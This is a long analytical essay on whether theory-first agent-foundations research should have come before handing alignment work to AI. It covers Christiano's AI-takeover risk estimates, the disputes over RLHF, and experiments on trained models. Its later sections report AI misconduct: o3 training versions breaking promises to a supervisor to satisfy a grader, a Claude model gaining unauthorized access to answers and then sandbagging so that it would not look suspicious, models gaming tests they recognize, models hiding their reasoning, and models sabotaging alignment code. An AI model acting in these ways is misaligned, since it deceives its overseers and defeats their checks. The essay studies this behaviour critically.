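In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He later returned to ARC, and in September 2026 he joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of losing control of AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years.

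He had two main reasons. The first was that AI might soon automate AI research completely, and the next six months could then bring more progress in algorithms than the previous nine years or so. The second was that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Christiano thought recent incidents had shown that this was not just a theoretical possibility. In 2019 he had told AI Impacts that he would change his mind if an AI behaved nicely only to win trust it meant to betray. Agents that cheat for reward and conceal it are close to that case, though not quite the same.

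He was blunter in three lectures in Toronto that November. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and people would have no more hope of stopping them than one person has of stopping the US military. If development went as fast as possible, he thought the odds of a takeover within three years were "something like a coin flip".

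Christiano told Patel (2026) the following week, in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He wanted companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could keep their models and methods from being stolen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying of this work, "I think they should stop that right now."

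His estimates over the years, including one from an April 2023 post about his views on "doom", were:

| Date | What he was estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Expected loss of the future's value from failure to align AI | About 10% |
| April 2023 | An AI takeover at any time | 22% |
| September 2026 | Loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | Loss of control within three years | 15% |
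| November 2026 | A takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | A takeover within three years at full speed | About even |

Only the two one-year figures measure nearly the same thing. The first row is about lost value, the second has no deadline, and the last assumes that nobody slows down. The 2026 estimates reflect both how soon he expected very powerful AI and how hard he thought it was to align.

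Christiano's biggest concession in the warning was that AI able to do the deferred research might become dangerous within months. He also put more weight on coordination than he had in the earlier debate, and wanted developers to slow down and governments to act together.

He conceded less about methods. Patel reports his view that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. In 2017 he had given about even odds that his own programme could work, so he was not confident of success then either. But there was now much less time to find something better.

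Christiano also did not say that MIRI's theory should have come first. The remaining hope, as Patel summarises it, is that AI systems will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving. That is still a form of deferral, under much worse conditions than Christiano described in 2017. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks this picture is remarkably close to one Christiano might have given in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano's warning is therefore strong testimony that capable AI is arriving too early, but it provides little evidence about whether more work on HRAD would have produced a usable theory by now.

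### The funders, the advisers and Taylor

Dewey's 2017 post remains his main public statement on HRAD. Karnofsky returned to the question of delegation in 2023, in a summary of a long exchange with Soares. Soares argued that an AI able to make major progress on alignment would have to revise its own ways of thinking, and would probably develop dangerous aims in the process. Karnofsky took this seriously but thought it less likely than Soares did, partly because an AI might learn a great deal by imitating human researchers.

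Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic in 2021. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that people were right to be alarmed at how little anyone understood about AI's inner workings. His proposed remedy was Olah's field, interpretability, which studies how trained networks work internally. He hoped it could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He shared some of MIRI's concern about opaque systems, but expected researchers to come to understand them by studying them after training.

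In 2023, Olah drew a graph of his uncertainty about how hard AI safety will be, ranging from easy to impossible. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, used the graph to explain his own position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones. Someone with this view can regard practical methods as a success so far and still think theory may become necessary.

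Steinhardt moved somewhat towards the theorists' way of arguing. In his essay series *More Is Different for AI* (2022), he observed that larger systems often gain abilities that smaller ones lack, so researchers can't simply extrapolate from current behaviour. He thought his colleagues in machine learning undervalued thought experiments about advanced AI. But he also thought experimental findings often carry over to later systems better than philosophers expect, and he did not call for a complete theory of agents.

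Taylor left MIRI in 2017 and became sceptical of both camps. In *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), she argued that funding and politics encouraged people to exaggerate how soon AGI would arrive. At the end of 2023 she published a case that alignment is difficult, drawing mostly on Yudkowsky's ideas and less on Christiano's. A commenter in the August 2026 discussion of Ngo's history, apparently Taylor, favoured conceptual progress, did not oppose more capable AI, and doubted that people had soundly distinguished alignment from capabilities.

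### Did practical alignment work mostly make AI more capable?

In the part of *What just happened* on practical research, Ngo accuses the people who set out to make AI safe of doing a great deal to make it powerful. He moved from DeepMind to OpenAI himself, and he includes himself in the criticism.

Ngo's main example is RLHF. At OpenAI, researchers interested in alignment used it to make language models follow instructions, and others built WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. Ngo says ChatGPT grew out of both projects. He thinks its launch in 2022 was among the events that accelerated AI most, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, helped start the company's first large language model and then led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. In its first paper, Anthropic presented a general language assistant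 as a way to study alignment, but the researchers had to build the assistant first.

Christiano has argued that RLHF was not very important to ChatGPT, and that training on good examples of dialogue would have had much the same effect. Ngo replies that people preferred the answers of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times larger, which he takes to have been trained on examples. But OpenAI's headline comparison was with GPT-3 itself, which had no such training, so the result can't show how much of the improvement required RLHF.

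Christiano and Ngo also disagree about whether faster progress can make AI safer. Christiano thought that if researchers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest in it more suddenly. Ngo finds this kind of argument too convenient. People used it to defend faster work on algorithms, larger investments and greater public attention, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. If AI can soon improve itself through software alone, as Christiano now fears, there may be no such limit. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't show what would have happened if less cautious researchers had done the same work a year or two later.

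*What just happened* credits Christiano with two predictions. He expected progress to be more gradual than Yudkowsky did, and he thought people might build AGI without a fundamentally new idea about intelligence. Ngo thinks Christiano was right about both but drew the wrong conclusion about research. In Ngo's view, Christiano and MIRI both thought a theory of intelligence would mainly be useful for building an AI from scratch, when people could instead use it to align neural networks that others had built without it. Ngo now favours agent foundations for this reason, though he has yet to show how the theory would apply to such networks.

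Several commenters challenged the charge. One asked how much alignment and capabilities would each have advanced if nobody had publicly worked on alignment, which nobody can observe. Another thought Anthropic had done more good safety research than the company that would otherwise have taken its place.

A different reply was that capabilities were much easier to advance, especially while AI was weak, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race to build it. If so, the alignment researchers may have had no better option, and their poor results don't prove that they reasoned badly. Ngo has a partial answer, since he does not claim to know that faster AI was bad for the world. He argues that people who tend to cause the opposite of what they intend should not have so much power, and that the field has failed to hold them to account.

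One commenter pointed out that if new concepts drive scientific progress, as Ngo believes, then successful work on agent foundations should make AI more capable too. MIRI had feared this when it stopped publishing most of its results. Ngo replied that he had intuitions about why such work helps alignment much more than capabilities, but acknowledged that his argument still had a deep gap.

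## What do the AI systems built since then show about the choice to wait?

Capable AI came from deep learning, the case in which Open Philanthropy's advisers had expected HRAD to help least. Developers trained very large neural networks on text and then rewarded them for completing tasks, without needing a theory of ideal reasoning. This fits what both sides expected, because MIRI also thought people could build capable AI without understanding it. Better evidence on the choice to wait would be whether HRAD has helped anyone understand the trained systems, and whether those systems can do the postponed research.

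### Four arguments for the theory

Rice and Manheim collected four arguments for HRAD, which depend to different degrees on the research succeeding. The most modest argument, called incidental utility, is that the research teaches people something useful about AI safety, even if other research matters more. Dai has defended decision theory on this ground, since it may help people understand failures caused by flawed ways of deciding.

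The other three correspond to the goals Rice had already distinguished: a rough theory that clears up confusion (deconfusion), one exact enough to build an agent from (precise specification), and one that can predict any agent (prediction). John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has argued for the prediction version. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to quantum mechanics but lets people calculate things they otherwise couldn't.

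All the arguments except incidental utility also imply that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without the theory. Rice and Manheim combine them into a single condition for making HRAD the priority:

$$S\land\neg M\land\big(D\lor(F\land U)\lor G\big).$$

$S$ means that AI safety matters, $M$ means that safety research on machine learning is likely to succeed, and $D$ means that a rough theory would help. $F$ means that people can find a precise theory, $U$ means that they can use it to align AI, and $G$ means that they can find one that predicts any agent. The symbols $\land$, $\lor$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "or" and "not". If $M$ is true, the condition fails, however good the theory is. Dewey's main doubt was whether people could use a precise theory to align AI ($U$).

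Events have most weakened the case for precise specification, because other people built capable AI by another method before anyone finished the theory. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) concede that modern AI is "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory", their name for the theory around AIXI. They add that people may build superintelligence before theory and practice come together. Two of the paper's authors, Hutter and Legg, had more reason than most to credit the theory. Still, the argument was about safe AI, and nobody has tested whether a system built from a finished theory would be safer.

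The same history makes one objection to HRAD look weaker. Rice and Manheim report that Dai stopped working on decision theory partly out of concern that it might speed up AI more than it helped alignment. So far, this kind of theory seems to have contributed very little to the leading systems.

### Do trained predictors resemble AIXI?

Dewey had looked for a case where a complete description of reasoning helped someone explain or fix a real system. The most promising candidate since then is a link between language models and Solomonoff induction. A language model reads text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If it assigned probability $p$ to the piece that came next, its loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit when $p$ is 1/2 and ten bits when $p$ is 1/1,024. Training adjusts the model to lower this loss.

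Solomonoff's predictor is extremely good by the same measure. Suppose the text $x$ comes from a source $\mu$ that a program of $K$ bits can describe. The predictor gives that program a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so its total weight for the text satisfies, roughly,

$$M(x)\ge 2^{-K}\mu(x),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad -\log_2 M(x)\le -\log_2\mu(x)+K.$$

However long the text is, the predictor loses at most about $K$ bits more than someone who knew the source from the start.

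Genewein and colleagues argue that training a huge model to predict internet text approximates Solomonoff induction with limited resources, and that the approximation improves as the model grows. Adding search and planning would give something like AIXI. They consider it an open question how far current agents do this. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disagrees, arguing that this kind of training fits the probabilities in the data supplied and does not weigh every program that might have produced it. It makes a partial exception for newer systems that also build symbolic models.

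These positions conflict less than they seem to, since two predictors can aim at the same score and work in completely different ways. But a safety argument needs more than a shared score. It needs three steps, from the ideal predictor to a trained network, from the network to an agent that plans, and from a theorem about ideal agents to that agent's behaviour. If each step had an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, all three would hold only about a third of the time. Rice and Manheim record a similar objection to HRAD from Rohin Shah, who expects its theories to be too imprecise to support conclusions several steps away.

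*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) shows what people might gain if the steps did hold. It treats AIXI as an idealisation of the preference for simplicity in large neural networks, and therefore as a suitable model of advanced agents. It then makes AIXI pessimistic by scaling up the agent's rewards so that they lie near the top of the range it thinks possible. Suppose that range is 0 to 1 and the agent usually gets 0.95. An unfamiliar plan that would earn 1 if it worked and 0 if it failed is then worth trying only if it has more than a 95 per cent chance of success. If the agent usually got 0.5, a chance just above 50 per cent would be enough. The agent also sometimes hands control to a mentor that is known to be safe. This is a sensible way to use AIXI to study caution, but the method would restrain a trained system only if that system weighed its prospects in much the same way.

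### Agents that predict themselves

Some of MIRI's more distinctive ideas have reached researchers at Google. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) set out to fix a fault that MIRI had emphasised in AIXI, that it stands outside the world it studies. Their agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so it can be uncertain about itself in the same way it is uncertain about everything else.

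Two agents that predict each other risk an endless regress. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this with a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that Fallenstein and others described in 2015. The oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and it answers at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. Each agent can then consider a set of hypotheses that includes the true world with both agents in it, and the agent's predictions converge on the truth.

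Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma get 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the player it betrays gets 0. If the agent believes that the other will match its choice with probability $r$, it expects $2r$ from cooperating and

$$r+3(1-r)=3-2r$$

from defecting. It should cooperate if $r$ is above three quarters. Against the 98 per cent copy in MIRI's agenda, cooperating is worth 1.96 and defecting 1.04. Philosophers who favour causal decision theory would reject this calculation.

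Meulemans and colleagues also compare their agent with current AI. Like their agent, a language model working as an agent predicts a sequence that contains both its observations and its actions. However, their agent updates its beliefs exactly, using one unbroken history, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent on batches of separate episodes. Meulemans and colleagues say that making a trained network reliably approximate the ideal is still an open problem. The theory's guarantees therefore do not yet apply to current AI.

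Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the same researchers, then trained small neural networks to play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*). Each network played half its games against another learner and half against opponents that followed fixed rules chosen at random. It wasn't told which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to infer this from the moves.

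The learners came to cooperate with one another. Because they had to adapt to unfamiliar opponents during a game, another learner could push them to cooperate on unfair terms. When two learners tried this on each other, both moved toward cooperation. If the experimenters removed the fixed-rule opponents or told the learners whom they were facing, the learners ended up defecting.

One of the two training methods in the experiment came from the embedded theory, but a standard reinforcement-learning method also produced cooperation. The cooperation also depended on exploitation over many rounds rather than on an agent recognizing that the other player resembled it. The experiment shows that agent theory can suggest useful work on trained systems, but it is weak evidence that the theory was needed.

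Another MIRI result concerns programs that can read each other's code. FairBot is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let $P$ be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other. If there is a proof of $P$, each FairBot finds it and cooperates, so arithmetic proves $\Box P\to P$. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves $P$, and the FairBots cooperate. The same theorem stopped MIRI's parent AI from approving its successor, but here it helps. FairBot can also cooperate with a version of itself written in another programming language, which a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself cannot do.

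*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits the proof to Vladimir Slepnev. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the proof in an analysis of agents whose strategies depend on reading one another's strategies. But it is much harder to prove anything about what a trained network will do than about what FairBot will do, because the network is a huge list of numbers.

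### Goals inside trained models

The idea that has spread furthest is closer to Taylor's argument about hidden reasoning than to any theorem. In 2019 Hubinger, MIRI's Garrabrant and three others gave the name "mesa-optimiser" to a trained model that searches for good options according to some objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) now explains the idea to students. A model that faces many situations may do better by planning than by memorising an answer to each. Its objective only has to agree with the training objective on the training data, so the two may differ on other data. The textbook also covers deceptive alignment, in which a model that understands it is being trained behaves well so that training will not change its objective.

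A model that seeks a high score behaves exactly like one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the scoring rewards the right things. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the scoring by training two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that tempted them to break a promise to a supervisor in order to finish.

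The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The trend also appeared on average across 14 programming tests, though its strength varied. These figures don't describe the o3 that customers used, which had safety training.

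This is relevant to Taylor's disagreement with Cotton-Barratt about whether a trained system's goals would be random. The late version's behaviour followed its predictions of what would score well, which is far from random but not what its developers intended. Højmark and colleagues do not claim to know whether reward is such a model's final goal or a means of protecting another goal.

The results give some support to deconfusion, since theorists had described the problem before anyone could measure it. But Højmark and colleagues needed trained models and a practical way to change the models' beliefs, and they used none of HRAD's axioms. Rice and Manheim mention the objection that machine learning research can clear up confusion too, and this experiment is a good example of that.

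The prediction argument has fared worse. Arghal, Chen and colleagues write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) that there is still no established way to reliably determine an AI agent's goals. They studied a fairly small language model moving through a grid toward a target square. They recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves from its internal activity. When the grid contained a locked door, the model always fetched the key and reached the target.

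The researchers then removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. It might have had a weak goal of collecting keys, or it might have learned that keys usually matter. A theory that could predict the behaviour of any agent would show which explanation is right and what the model would do in a different setting. Researchers are still working on a single model in a grid that it can see completely.

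*Utility Engineering* (2025) is somewhat encouraging for HRAD. It tested whether language models choose consistently between pairs of outcomes. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has preferences that no utility function can represent. Larger models had fewer such cycles, and a utility function described their choices better. If this trend continues, real agents may come to resemble ideal ones more closely. But a model's stated choices might be consistent without guiding what it does during a long task.

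### Can people still find a useful theory?

Slepnev is apparently also the early contributor who no longer wanted to oversell agent foundations. This concession is significant because someone who found one of the field's best-known results and still enjoys the work has little reason to play down its uses. But it applies only to current AI, and he left it to others to decide whether the field deserves funding.

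Another commenter in the same discussion thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, life before Darwin or mathematical thought before Turing. He thought the best theories are so simple that almost nobody can imagine them beforehand, which makes it hard to tell a messy subject from one that people don't yet understand. He acknowledged that this isn't true in every field.

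Ngo's examples are good reasons not to give up on a theory, but they are poor evidence about the chance of finding one, because he chose them from subjects where someone had found one. A further comment suggests a more modest hope, that a theory of trained networks could hold only under some conditions and still help the people who build them. Aristotle's physics is limited in this way, since it describes fairly well how things move through air and water near the Earth but fails elsewhere.

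The commenters also disagreed about whether theory has to come first. One pointed out that people had steam engines for more than a century before they had thermodynamics, and that the engines gave scientists something to measure. Another answered that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat. In both accounts, theory and engineering developed together, which is what those who favoured waiting hoped would happen with AI. But when a boiler exploded, other engineers could find out why, while MIRI's argument was about a machine whose first serious failure might leave nobody alive to do so.

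There is also some recent theory that neither side planned. One commenter, who thought Christiano's and Amodei's general outlook had held up well, named several promising lines of work, including mathematical theories of how networks learn, some multi-agent game theory, and attempts to define an agent with causal diagrams. The commenter didn't think any of it was ready to use in AI systems. Ngo replied that he would count at least the game theory and the definition of an agent as agent foundations, and that none of this work needed hands-on experiments with language models. If he is right, agent foundations is broader than HRAD, and its prospects depend less on MIRI's four topics.

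### Has AI begun the deferred research?

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work. The estimate, which used ratings from Anthropic's own models, covers AI research in general, so it doesn't show how much Claude contributed to alignment.

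The mathematical results are easier to judge. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026. In one, AI proved that the equations for a fluid under an outside force can break down in finite time. In another, it proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies, roughly, that quantum computers can have an enormous advantage only on problems with special structure. This second proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. These results strongly support Christiano's expectation that AI would do valuable research before it could overpower anyone. An AI that can prove such theorems could presumably prove many of the kind MIRI's researchers worked on.

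In both cases, however, people had already stated the question and knew what would count as an answer. MIRI's main difficulty was finding good questions, rather than proving theorems. Logical induction worked because of the idea of judging a reasoner by how well it resists exploitation by traders. A computer can check that an algorithm meets this standard, but not that the standard describes good reasoning.

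AI has produced more than proofs of existing conjectures. Genewein and colleagues also mention faster ways to multiply matrices and a contest in which AI agents compete to suggest new uses for drugs. People can check these results by timing the algorithm or, eventually, testing the drug. AI has made most of its progress on what Taylor called learning problems, where people can score an answer fairly quickly, but nobody has a quick test for a definition of trust or agency.

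This doesn't make AI useless for finding definitions. Logical induction won support partly because so many desirable properties followed from one requirement. An AI could propose hundreds of definitions and work out the consequences of each, leaving people to choose among them. The cost of such a search is also falling. Genewein and colleagues think the computing cost of a fixed AI task could plausibly fall at least fourfold each year. Since

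$$4^6=4{,}096,$$

a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. People would then have far more candidates than they could examine carefully, so their own judgement would limit progress.

Attempts to automate alignment research directly have a less impressive record. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and solve the main technical problems within four years. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but disbanded the team in May 2024. The disbanding is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about whether the idea can work, since the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

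In *What just happened*, Ngo lists building automated alignment researchers among the strategies most likely to repeat the field's past mistakes. He thinks it is very similar to work that simply makes AI more capable. His warning is fair, because an AI that can do alignment research can probably do most other AI research too. But developers are automating AI research anyway, and alignment researchers would fall further behind if they refused to use the same tools.

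*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), apparently by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, raises a different objection, that current alignment is not good enough for AI to take over from here. It also rejects the view that alignment is only one clever idea away, and calls for ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what people intend. This opposes the simplest plan for delegation, but it doesn't favour HRAD either, because it recommends work on trained systems.

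### Can people trust AI with this work?

Some researchers have become much less worried. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current methods to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, a figure that assumes no further progress on alignment. If they are right, $M$ in Rice and Manheim's condition is true, and HRAD was never the priority. However, the article also reports that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

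These changes of mind deserve some weight, because both men knew the arguments for pessimism. Current models understand what people ask for far better than many theorists expected. But delegation also requires them to do the work honestly when nobody can easily check it, and the 2026 evidence on that is worse.

Højmark and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In their own tests of o3's training versions, about 30 per cent of the transcripts contained explicit reasoning about the grader, and in about 40 per cent the final action was aimed at the grader.

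Models also notice when someone is testing them. Some models that Højmark and colleagues studied recognized a conflict between grader and user as a test, and sided with the user because they expected that answer to score well. A good result on such a test may therefore reveal little about what the model would do elsewhere. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that these models were becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve difficult problems without showing their reasoning. This weakens Christiano's plan, because an overseer who can't see the reasoning has to judge by results.

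As Dewey had hoped, developers got warnings before any catastrophe. They found cheating and deception in models that could not take over the world, and they could study what had happened. The same evidence also fits Soares's view that a careful team would notice its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it quickly. Højmark and colleagues explain why a fix might be difficult. The usual remedy is to train on cases where the wrong aim leads to the wrong behaviour, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will do well on those cases too, so training has nothing to penalise. Christiano's warning that autumn suggests he no longer thought developers had much time to find something better.

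In early 2026, one alignment researcher compared AI safety with earlier engineering efforts and guessed that 10 to 20 per cent of the work was done and that people would probably not finish in time. The researcher expected AI to help a great deal but was not willing to let it align itself unsupervised, partly because experimenters had already shown misaligned models sabotaging code for alignment research. The percentage is only a guess because nobody knows how large the whole task is, but even rare sabotage would be a serious problem for delegating the work to AI.

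The danger is greatest in the part of the research that MIRI cared about most. A proof checker will reject a false proof from a model that seeks approval, but it can't show that the model's definition of a trustworthy successor is wrong. The model may therefore propose a definition because reviewers will like it. Developers could ask AI only for proofs about definitions that people have chosen, but people would then have to find the right definitions themselves while AI was improving quickly.
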